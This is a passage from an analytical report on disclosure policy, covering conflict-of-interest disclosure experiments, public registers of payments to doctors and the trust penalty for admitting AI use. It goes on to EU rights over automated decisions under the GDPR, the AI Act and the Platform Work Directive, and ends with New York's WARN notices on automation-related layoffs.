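Part of the explanation is that users find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, even when they know it is worthless. In an experiment that Cain ran with Don Moore, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggestion that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to mislead them in that direction. Their answers still followed the suggestion, and the warnings made no significant difference.

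Users also don't know how much to correct the advice. A note that an adviser "is paid based on how high" the guess is doesn't show whether the adviser added $1 or $10. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the users' half of the coin experiment online, giving participants the average advice from the original study. Errors were 34 per cent larger among people who received the worse advice with the disclosure than among those who received the milder advice without it. Because the advice was simulated, the experiment did not retest how advisers behave.

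Robertson found that disclosure improved people's estimates when they could also get advice from someone without a conflict. But participants were poor judges of when they needed such advice, so he doubts that the market would supply enough of it. He also found that disclosure may hurt people in the many cases where a conflicted adviser's advice is sound, because they discount advice they should have followed.

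The rest of the explanation lies with the advisers. They may have exaggerated strategically, adding $4 in advance if they expected estimators to subtract $4. Another possibility is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, treat these as separate routes to more biased advice. The coin experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, since both would raise the advice.

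An experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, comes closer to testing whether disclosure makes advisers feel free to mislead. Advisers recommended one of two prize draws, A or B. Nearly everyone preferred A, but advisers with a conflict won a prize only if the other person chose B. With only two options, they could not exaggerate their advice to offset the discounting they expected. If disclosure made them feel free to mislead, more of them should have recommended B. The share who did rose only from 77 to 88 per cent with disclosure, which could easily be chance.

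The draws advisers then chose for themselves are better evidence of licensing. Advisers whose partner had picked B could privately take either draw. Without disclosure, only 33 per cent took A, the better draw, perhaps because choosing B helped them believe that their advice had been honest. With disclosure, 62 per cent took A. In a second version with bigger prizes, the gap was smaller (44 against 65 per cent) and no longer significant.

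Moral licensing, the idea that people behave worse after doing something good or being reminded of their virtues, has held up poorly outside this literature. In 2014 Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times, once with 940 participants, to reproduce a well-known result in which people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity or cooperated less. All three attempts failed. Their 2015 review of 91 studies still found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for publication bias in 2019, the effect shrank to between zero and a little over half its original size, depending on the method.

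Those studies mostly concern good deeds followed by unrelated choices, so they do not directly test advisers who have issued a warning, but they do make licensing a doubtful explanation. Disclosure could still cause the same harm without licensing if advisers exaggerated strategically and recipients discounted the advice too little. The finding that disclosure worsens advice has also held up better than the licensing theory, although the research group that first reported it ran most of the repeat experiments.

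### Pressure to comply

Disclosure can also change the relationship between adviser and advisee. In the prize-draw experiment with members of the public in Pittsburgh, advisers handed over their recommendation in person and watched the advisee choose. When the conflict of interest was hidden, 42 per cent of advisees chose the inferior draw, B. When advisers disclosed that they would win only if the advisee chose B, 76 per cent chose it. With prizes about two and a half times as valuable, disclosure raised the share from 30 to 75 per cent.

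People who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less but followed it more. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar in the street, because a warning ("I gain if you choose B") also sounds like a request, and refusing it to someone's face is awkward. People who knew of the conflict reported feeling more uncomfortable about turning the advice down and wanting more to help, but they did not enjoy helping. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found, in experiments that mostly used medical scenarios, that patients also complied because they worried that ignoring the advice would look like accusing their doctor of dishonesty.

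The pressure depends heavily on who makes the disclosure. When participants learned of the conflict from their written instructions and the adviser did not know that they knew, 53 per cent chose the inferior draw, compared with 75 per cent when the adviser told them. Letting people decide in private or change their minds later also reduced the pressure. Under most targeted transparency mandates, people already don't have to face the company, as when a shopper reads a label or an investor reads accounts. The danger is greatest where the law makes a doctor, broker or financial adviser deliver the warning personally.

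### Does publishing a practice make it look normal?

Disclosure might also do harm by showing people that others behave worse than they do. The standard evidence is an experiment that Wesley Schultz and colleagues published in 2007. They left notes on doors in San Marcos, California, comparing each household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less started using more.

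When homes move toward a published average, increases by those below it can cancel out cuts by those above it. Suppose two homes use 20 units a day and two use 10, so the published average is 15. If the first two each cut their use by 2 units and the other two each add 2, the homes become more alike but total use does not change.

Schultz's team also found that when the note carried a smiling face for households below the average, their use did not rise significantly. The face signalled approval of low use, while the average alone showed only what was common. Hunt Allcott's 2011 evaluation of similar reports, which an American company mailed to hundreds of thousands of homes, found that they cut electricity use by about 2 per cent. The homes that had used least did not increase their use. Those reports also included approving messages, so the electricity evidence suggests that normalisation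 is a risk mainly when a disclosure gives no sign of what counts as good.

Registers of conflicts of interest usually give no such sign. A doctor who accepts a few lunches a year can look up colleagues who accept thousands of dollars and conclude that her own conduct is modest. There is little direct evidence that this happens. The closest result is about the people who read disclosures, not those who make them. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that people who read a blogger's disclosure could take it as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant.

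The rise in published executive pay looks similar, although executives could use the figures to bargain. Publishing how many decisions firms delegate to AI could carry the same risk if the figures showed only what is typical. A drinking-water report carries less of this risk because it compares each reading with a legal limit.

### Advisers who avoid the conflict

In all the coin, house and prize-draw experiments, the researchers imposed the conflict of interest on the adviser, but many professionals can refuse one. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether having that choice changes the result in *Nothing to Declare*. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within 10.

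In the first experiment, advisers had an unavoidable reason to push the guess up, and disclosure backfired as before. In the next two, they could choose to be paid for an accurate guess or paid more for one that was far too high.

| | Advisers who took the conflict | Dots added to the true number in the advice | User's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict unavoidable | | | |
| Undisclosed | all | 29 | $1.37 |
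| Disclosed | all | 92 | $0.65 |
| Conflict optional, experiment 2 | | | |
| Undisclosed | 63% | 62 | $0.71 |
| Disclosed | 33% | 8 | $1.73 |
| Conflict optional, experiment 3 | | | |
| Undisclosed | 39% | 57 | $1.49 |
| Disclosed | 16% | 23 | $2.53 |

*Averages from Sah and Loewenstein. The difference in users' earnings is not statistically significant where the conflict was unavoidable.*

Disclosure roughly halved the number of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest, and users earned more. Most advisers who refused it gave ethical reasons, but refusing also helped their reputation, since users who knew of the refusal trusted them more. Advisers who accepted the conflict gave no worse advice when they had to disclose it, perhaps because people can't easily feel excused by admitting to a conflict they chose.

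In the third experiment, some advisers could choose whether to disclose. All 65 who had refused the conflict said so, and 11 of the 20 who had accepted it disclosed it. Users saw a message when their adviser declined to disclose, which made silence hard to overlook. Jin and colleagues found in a laboratory game that people often fail to treat silence as bad news, so a voluntary scheme may work less well when nothing draws attention to a missing disclosure.

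The experiments also let participants refuse a conflict of interest easily and gave them no way to lie. A surgeon paid several hundred dollars per operation has a conflict whenever a patient asks whether to have surgery, and cannot avoid it without changing how hospitals pay surgeons. Other professionals may keep the benefit and restructure it so that they no longer have to disclose it, which Cain counts among disclosure's perverse effects.

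Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure looks best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In medicine, bias is often unintentional, and few patients can imagine that it affects their own doctor. This criticism applies less to the avoidance result, which does not depend on users interpreting the disclosure well. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, report a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

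### The register of payments to doctors

For decades, American drug companies have paid doctors for speeches, advice, travel and meals. A law passed in 2010 makes drug and device manufacturers report these payments, and the federal government publishes them online under each doctor's name. If the results of the avoidance experiments hold in real life, doctors should have started refusing the payments.

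Studies that Deck and Tracy review found that the federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment, but that the money went to fewer doctors, in larger sums. Similarly, a comparison of states with and without their own public disclosure laws found that payments fell for doctors who had been accepting less than $100 and rose for those who had been accepting more.

Suppose a company pays ten doctors $90 each, $900 in total. After the public register opens, seven of them decide that a few lunches are not worth being named in it. The company spends the same $900 on the other three, who now receive $300 each. The average across the ten doctors is still $90. Seven patients in ten now have a doctor without a conflict, but the remaining conflicts are more than three times as large.

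In the state data, disclosure seems to have discouraged only small conflicts, which is a problem for Sah and Loewenstein's view that disclosure is self-calibrating. They argue that a bigger payment is more tempting but also more embarrassing, so publicity should discourage large conflicts as well as small ones. Perhaps doctors who accept large sums don't see them as shameful, or even regard them as proof of their standing. Or perhaps so few patients consult the register that doctors are never embarrassed.

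Some state and local evidence is more favourable. One study found that Massachusetts's own disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. The fall included generic versions, which companies have little reason to promote, so doctors may have become more cautious overall instead of just resisting sales pressure. In the District of Columbia, which also made companies report their marketing costs, spending fell between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein note that nobody can tell whether doctors or companies made that change, and without a comparison group the fall may have had other causes.

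The field evidence therefore does not show that disclosure generally backfires or that it generally works. Publishing payments appears to deter some conflicts of interest, particularly small ones, and may make the rest larger. Whether prescribing improves matters most for patients, and payment totals alone do not measure that.

### The penalty for admitting to AI use

People who disclose that they used AI are penalised even when they have no conflict of interest. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI for a task. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients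 trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less when the designer disclosed it. Even people who knew AI well and used it often trusted disclosers less.

The researchers trace the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing the job in a proper and accepted way. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss. Sometimes the loss of trust is warranted. If software grades essays badly, students ought to trust the grades less, and a mandate relies on that reaction. But people who used AI carefully are also trusted less, which gives them a reason not to disclose it.

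Silence carries its own risk. People who are exposed as having used AI lose even more trust than those who admit it, according to the researchers' own account, the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. Whether hiding pays therefore depends on the chance of being caught:

hiding pays if: chance of exposure × loss if exposed > loss from disclosing is false

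Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 18 points and being found out lowers it by 30. Hiding then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 60 per cent, because 0.6 × 30 = 18. If only one user in five is found out, hiding loses an average of 6 points, a third of the loss from disclosure.

This reverses the unravelling argument, in which good performers disclose first and audiences infer that those who stay silent are worse. Here the careful user of AI gains nothing by disclosing, and a rival who stays silent looks better than either of them deserves. A mandate changes the calculation only if someone can detect a false denial. If the chance of exposure were one in five, a fine would have to hurt as much as losing another 60 points of trust before honesty became the better choice. The advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments could not make false denials, because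 the researchers guaranteed that every disclosure was true.

The researchers do not know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable. It may not be universal either. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared more and less detailed notices about the use of AI in news writing, and found that not all of them reduced trust in the publisher. Readers wanted to know about the AI, but knowing could make them trust the article less.

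## What do European rights to notice of automated decisions achieve?

People who admit to using AI lose other people's trust, so an organisation has little reason to volunteer that software took a decision about someone. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations that let software alone take an important decision about a person to say so, explain the logic and usually offer a human review. People who use these rights on their own often gain little. The clearest successes came when unions and campaigners used them to gather evidence for court.

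These duties differ from most targeted transparency mandates. A restaurant grade gives every passer-by the same fact in the same form, whereas a GDPR notice goes only to the person affected, in the organisation's own words. Nobody compiles the notices, so outsiders can't compare one bank with another.

### What the GDPR requires

Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation that holds personal data to tell people about any solely automated decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for them. Most organisations put this in a privacy policy, which they write before making any decisions, so it tends to be general. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later, along with a copy of their data. The organisation normally has a month to answer and can't charge.

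Article 22 of the GDPR limits the decisions themselves by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by another law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, put their side of the case and contest the decision. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaches these rights up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

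Suppose a bank's software rejects an online loan application. The bank should already have notified the applicant that software would decide. She can then use Article 15 to ask how the software reached its decision, and Article 22 to require the bank to have an employee reconsider it.

Lawyers disagreed for years about how much the GDPR requires a bank to tell an applicant rejected by an automated decision. In a 2017 paper, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision, because the only mention of one is in the preamble, which is not binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as contesting a decision. The disagreement mattered in practice, because a rejected applicant who is told only that the bank considers income,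 address and payment history does not know what to contest.

### How the Court of Justice has read these rights

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed a gap in the rules with its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it made no decisions, because it supplied the score and the bank decided whether to lend.

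The EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit agency SCHUFA had argued that only the bank made a decision. If that had been right, nobody would have owed the loan applicant a useful answer, because the bank didn't know how the score worked. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

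The phrase "draws strongly" is open to interpretation. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If a bank lent to four in ten low scorers after an employee had read their bank statements, the agency could argue that the score was only one of several factors.

In February 2025 the Court largely settled the dispute about explanations, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that an agency could instead show how far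 different data would have changed the result.

Suppose the phone company requires a score of 70 and the customer has 62. The agency could tell her that she lost 10 points for moving house twice in three years, and that she would otherwise have scored 72 and got the contract. She could then check whether the record of her moves is right, or argue that moving house does little to predict whether someone will pay a €10 bill. She doesn't need to know the weights of the other factors.

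The Court also ruled that a member state can't use a general rule to deny people access to information whose release would expose a company's trade secrets, as Austrian law normally did. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Companies can no longer end a request by claiming secrecy, but a person who wants to challenge the claim still has to take it to an authority. The dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and the Austrian court waited from 2022 to 2025 for answers to its questions.

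### The human who signs

Both cases concerned decisions with no real human involvement, and most of these protections apply only to such decisions. If an employee makes the final decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the organisation can argue that it doesn't have to explain the logic either. Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 to prevent abuse of this rule. Under them, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

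An outsider can rarely tell whether a review was merely token. Suppose a platform's software flags 200 accounts a day for closure, and one employee confirms them all in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each account, which may be enough to spot an obvious mistake but not to hear the driver's side. The most useful evidence would be how often the employee disagrees with the software, and only the platform has that figure. Employing someone to approve the software's proposals may also cost less than explaining them, which makes it an easy way to get around the rule.

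Many automated systems fall outside the rule even when employers aren't trying to avoid it, because the systems only advise managers. According to FES, a German political foundation close to the Social Democratic Party, a 2024 survey found that algorithmic management influenced the work of 42.3 per cent of EU workers. Algorithmic management can mean software that plans shifts, ranks staff or sets targets. When a manager makes the formal decision, the GDPR gives workers no right to notice of an automated decision, although they can still ask for their personal data.

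### What happens when people ask

Organisations have often responded badly to people's requests for their data. In *Collectively Exercising the Right of Access*, Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018) worked with volunteers who sent more than a hundred such requests and shared the replies. Many organisations broke the rules, and the volunteers generally did not think the replies helped them understand how organisations used their data. The volunteers made their requests before the GDPR took effect, under an earlier law with a similar right of access and weaker penalties.

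Stronger penalties did not end the problem. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €10 million fine for Uber, after more than 170 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. Among other failings, Uber had made its request form unnecessarily hard to find in the drivers' app and sent drivers their data in files that were difficult to interpret.

The main finding of FES's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond* is that authorities widely underenforce data rights at work, and that countries differ sharply in how they apply them. The right of access is one of the exceptions. In many countries, a worker who sues an employer has to prove the claim but has no formal way to obtain the employer's documents beforehand. Workers can use an access request instead. An employee disputing unpaid hours, for example, can ask for the digital records of her shifts.

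#### The Uber and Ola rulings

The best-known example is a set of cases that drivers brought in Amsterdam in 2020 against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, with the support of a British drivers' union. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the main claims. Six Uber drivers wanted to know how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Uber had closed the accounts of four other drivers after its software flagged suspected fraud, and they challenged the closures. Ola drivers made similar requests for information.

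A lower court sided mostly with Uber in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld most of the drivers' claims in April 2023. It ordered both companies to hand over specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. In three of the four account closures, Uber had not shown that a human was meaningfully involved. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the software's result.

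The court therefore looked at what the reviewers could actually do, and Uber had to provide the proof. This makes the word "solely" a smaller loophole in court than it seems on paper. The Amsterdam judges also rejected the companies' argument that the drivers were abusing the right of access by seeking information for purposes other than protecting their data.

The rulings still had narrow effects. They came almost three years after the drivers went to court, and they entitled those drivers to information without requiring Uber to publish anything for other drivers. Later in 2023 a court found that Uber had not fully complied and owed €584,000 in penalties. A driver without a union would have struggled to pay for the case and for the return to court to enforce the result.

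### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, extends beyond solely automated decisions. It covers decisions an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. High-risk uses include hiring, managing staff, credit scoring, marking exams and deciding who receives public benefits. People affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could no longer avoid giving an explanation by having a manager approve the software's ranking.

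The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. People also have to know that AI was involved before they can ask about it. Article 26 deals with this by requiring organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to take or help take decisions about them. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system.

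In July 2026 an amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems in staff management until 2 December 2027, according to Agitano's *KI am Arbeitsplatz* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue that it has applied since the original start date, August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also appears to have postponed the rules that define them. Article 86 is therefore probably not safe to rely on before December 2027.

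### What platforms must tell their workers

The most detailed European rules apply to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or take decisions about them. Its rules on these systems also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

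Platforms must give workers a written document in plain language. For monitoring systems, it must state what the platform tracks, why, and who receives the data. For decision-making systems, it must list the kinds of decision they make or support, the main factors they use and how much each matters. It must also give the grounds on which the platform can suspend an account or refuse payment. Workers receive a short version by their first working day, and again before any change that affects their working conditions. Applicants receive the short version before recruitment begins.

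Workers' representatives get a full version before the platform starts using a system or makes such changes. Representatives and national authorities can also ask for it at any time. Every six months, platforms must report how many people work through them. On request, they must also disclose workers' average hours and income.

Because the directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions, a platform cannot avoid its duties by adding a human reviewer. It also regulates individual decisions more strictly than the GDPR does:

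- Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
- The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect.
- Workers can ask for a review of the decision, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

The people who check automated decisions must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how these decisions affect workers. If the evaluation finds that a decision infringed someone's rights, the platform must, where necessary, change the system or stop using it.

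Platforms must also consult representatives before making decisions likely to lead to new automated systems or substantial changes to existing ones. Representatives can bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one. Unlike American plant-closing notices, this information should arrive before the company decides and go to people with time and help to study it. But after consulting representatives, the platform can go ahead even if they object.

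Delivery riders may never meet one another, a practical obstacle that the GDPR does not address. The directive also requires platforms to give them a private way to communicate with each other and their representatives, and bars the company from monitoring it. Courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential material. Breaches of the rules on automated management can bring fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

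Most workers can't use these rights yet. An EU directive generally binds a private company only once a member state has written it into national law, and states had until 2 December 2026 to do so. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done it, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. The organisation estimates that the EU has about 43 million platform workers. The European Commission can take late governments to court. It did so when Germany was slow to protect whistleblowers, and Germany had to pay €34 million. Some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, and employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

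#### Spain's earlier law

Spain's "rider law", adopted in 2021, is a simpler version of collective notice. It gives workers' elected representatives the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or dismissal. It covers all employers with such representatives, including factories, shops and banks, whereas the EU directive covers only platforms. It does not require employers to pay for an expert or to explain particular decisions to individual workers.

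The same law presumes that delivery riders are employees. Self-employed riders have no works council, so a platform that treated its riders as self-employed could avoid both duties. Glovo, a large Spanish delivery company, kept using self-employed riders until December 2024, when it announced that it would switch to employing them. So the riders who prompted the law were among the workers least able to use its right to information. The directive partly avoids this problem by giving self-employed workers their own right to notice, but their representatives can use the collective rights only if national law provides for such representatives.

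### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is also considering changes that would weaken the GDPR's rights. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws meant to reduce costs for business. It estimates the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The part that postponed the AI Act's duties is already law, but the GDPR changes are not.

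On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed its position on them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), covers the new rules on notice and access requests but does not mention automated decisions. The best guide to the Council's view of Article 22 is a June draft in its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

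| | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Required unless the person already has the information | Not required in simple, low-risk dealings if the person can be assumed to know | Similar; the June draft rules out the exception for employers and public bodies |
| Access requests | Organisation can refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | Could also refuse if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data | Could refuse if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention" |
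| Solely automated decisions | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed under conditions | June draft keeps the prohibition |
| When a decision is "necessary" for a contract | A court can consider whether a human could decide equally well | The possibility of a human decision would not matter | June draft keeps the Commission's change |

*The main proposed changes to rights over automated decisions.*

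The change to notice would matter least. The Council's June draft would not exempt complex uses of data from formal notice. Its example of a relationship that needs no formal notice is a craftsman and his clients, and few craftsmen use software to make important decisions about clients.

#### Access requests

The Commission's limit on access requests would matter much more, because it would revive the argument that Uber and Ola lost in Amsterdam. It would also reverse the approach of the Court of Justice. In October 2023 the Court held that a German patient who suspected errors in dental treatment could get a free copy of their records without giving a reason, even if the aim was to hold the dentist liable.

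Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec, in work for the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), a research body linked to Europe's unions, examined how the proposed amendments might have changed the outcome of four past disputes. Workers had won these disputes, which included the Uber and Ola cases, or they had led regulators to act. Ponce Del Castillo and Le Bonniec concluded that employers would have more grounds to refuse requests for records. Workers might have to word their requests more precisely, challenge refusals or pay a lawyer to obtain records the employer already holds. Ponce Del Castillo said a worker could be right about unlawful surveillance "and still be unable to prove it".

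The study is a legal prediction, and the ETUI has an interest in the result. But the EU's data protection authorities, which have less at stake, have raised the same concern. In February they warned in a joint opinion that the proposal would clearly weaken the right of access, according to taz's *Kritik an Digital-Reformen*.

The Council's version answers much of the objection. A driver seeking evidence of an unfair dismissal has a purpose beyond data protection, which could count against him under the Commission's text, but he has no abusive intention. Lewis Silkin's example of abuse is someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the organisation. But the June draft also listed requests made to adversely affect a judicial procedure, and an employer facing a lawsuit could try to stretch that phrase to cover a worker gathering evidence. The reference to near-identical requests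 should also worry a union that helps hundreds of members send the same one, although the employer would have to prove an intention to harm.

#### Article 22

The Commission would replace the ban on solely automated decisions with conditional permission. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that such decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. The Council began to move away from this approach early in the negotiations. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22.

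The June draft kept the looser test of necessity. Today, a driver whose account Uber's software has closed can argue that the company didn't need software to decide, because an employee could have done so equally well. That argument would no longer be enough under the new test. Uber could rely on its contract with the driver to let software decide, as long as it offered a human review afterwards. The driver would have to contest the decision after it had cut off his income.

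Platform workers would lose less from this than other people, because the Omnibus does not amend the Platform Work Directive. Once their governments have adopted the directive, only a human will be able to close their accounts. Loan applicants and non-platform workers have no such rule.

The text could still change. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The two institutions will then negotiate. In March 2026 EU leaders wanted to finish all the pending packages by the end of the year, but according to Lewis Silkin they now aim for the end of 2027.

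### Individual or collective notice?

European law has gradually moved from telling the person affected to telling an organised group as well.

| Law | What triggers it | Who is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Decisions by software alone | The person affected | In general terms beforehand; in detail on request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output | The person affected | On request, after the decision |
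| Spain's 2021 law | Algorithms that affect working conditions | Workers' representatives | As part of regular information from the employer |
| Platform Work Directive | Systems that take or support decisions | Workers, representatives, authorities | Before use, before changes and on request |

Individual notice breaks the action cycle at several points, because the person has to read a privacy policy, realise that software may have taken the decision, send a request, understand the reply and know how to object. Each success affects only one decision and costs the organisation little. In the case of the €10 phone contract, the customer's effort was out of proportion to anything she could gain for herself.

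A single reply also can't show whether a system treats people unfairly. Suppose a platform's software treats night work as a sign of fraud, and closes the accounts of 5 per cent of night drivers but only 2 per cent of day drivers. A night driver who loses his account sees one decision and can't tell whether the time of his shifts had anything to do with it. If a union collects the records of 50 drivers from each group, it can expect about one closure among the day drivers and two or three among the night drivers, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each group it can expect 20 and 50:

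standard error of the gap = √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/1,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The 3-point gap is more than 3.5 times the standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Researchers and unions have started to pool data in this way. For a report by the European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research, platform workers in Austria, Belgium, France, Poland and Spain requested copies of their personal data and donated them for study. Mahieu and his co-authors also concluded that access requests work better when people make them together, because people can judge a reply only by comparing it with others.

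Collective notice depends on workers' representatives, and many workplaces have none. It also relies on the company to describe its own system, so an employer can leave out what it wants to hide. So far nobody has good evidence that collective notice changes how companies use algorithms. The directive is too new, and Spain's law has no clear comparison group because it applied to every employer with workers' representatives at once.

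Notifying workers' representatives changes what companies do more effectively than notifying individuals. Representatives can learn about a system before it affects anyone, hire an expert, and raise a complaint on behalf of everyone it covers, although how much the company concedes also depends on their bargaining power. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that EU digital policy is moving the other way, by leaving compliance to individual organisations and weakening the collective processes that labour protection relies on.

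Article 80(2) of the GDPR lets member states authorise organisations such as unions to bring a case without a mandate from a named person. FES wants the EU to require member states to give this authorisation. A union could then challenge a scoring system without asking a worker to risk her job by putting her name to the complaint.

Individual access would still be necessary, because it gives representatives a way to check what the company tells them. If a platform tells a union that customer ratings count for little when it allocates work, the union can ask its members to request their records and see whether drivers with lower ratings get fewer trips. If the EU adopts the Commission's proposed limit on access requests, platforms could resist those requests by arguing that the members want the records for a purpose other than data protection.

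## What do firms report when asked about automation?

Two disclosure schemes in New York deal directly with automation. The state asks employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed, and New York City requires employers to publish audits of the software they use to choose staff. Few firms have disclosed anything under either scheme. Firms decide for themselves whether they are covered, so nobody can be sure why the rest have disclosed nothing.

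### The layoff form

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act is a stricter version of the federal law on plant closures. It usually requires employers with at least 50 staff to give 90 days' notice of a closure or mass layoff. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that employers would also have to disclose in these notices whether AI had played a part. Clark and Foreman noted in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* that she gave no guidance on how employers should present the information or what the state would do with it.

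Since March 2025, New York's WARN notice form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those that tick it must name the technology. By February 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked about adopting AI tools. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported the same result in May, after a full year. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, wrote in December that no notice had cited AI in the year since the change, but gave no newer count of filings.

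### Why did nobody tick the box?

AI may simply have caused few of these layoffs. Employers gave reasons such as bankruptcy, a lost contract or a move elsewhere. In a Gallup poll published in June 2026, only 1 per cent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason they lost their jobs. If automation contributed to a share *p* of layoffs, and each of 160 companies answered truthfully and independently, the chance that none would tick the box is:

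(1 − p)^160

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 20 per cent, so the result would not be surprising. If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance is about 3 in 10,000.

The true share is probably above 1 per cent, because the form covers any contribution from automation, while Gallup counted only the main reason. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks US job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total. Because this is a share of jobs rather than companies, a few large employers could account for much of it. Most of those cuts also came after the first New York filings. Even so, it is hard to believe that automation contributed to none of the layoffs at 160 companies.

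Many employers may have left the box blank because they did not know what it meant. The legislature never added the question to the WARN Act, so companies could doubt that they had to answer. The form also does not make clear whether automation has to be the only cause. A bank might buy software that drafts reports, stop replacing analysts who leave, and close the department a year later when business is slow. Its managers could sincerely blame the slowdown.

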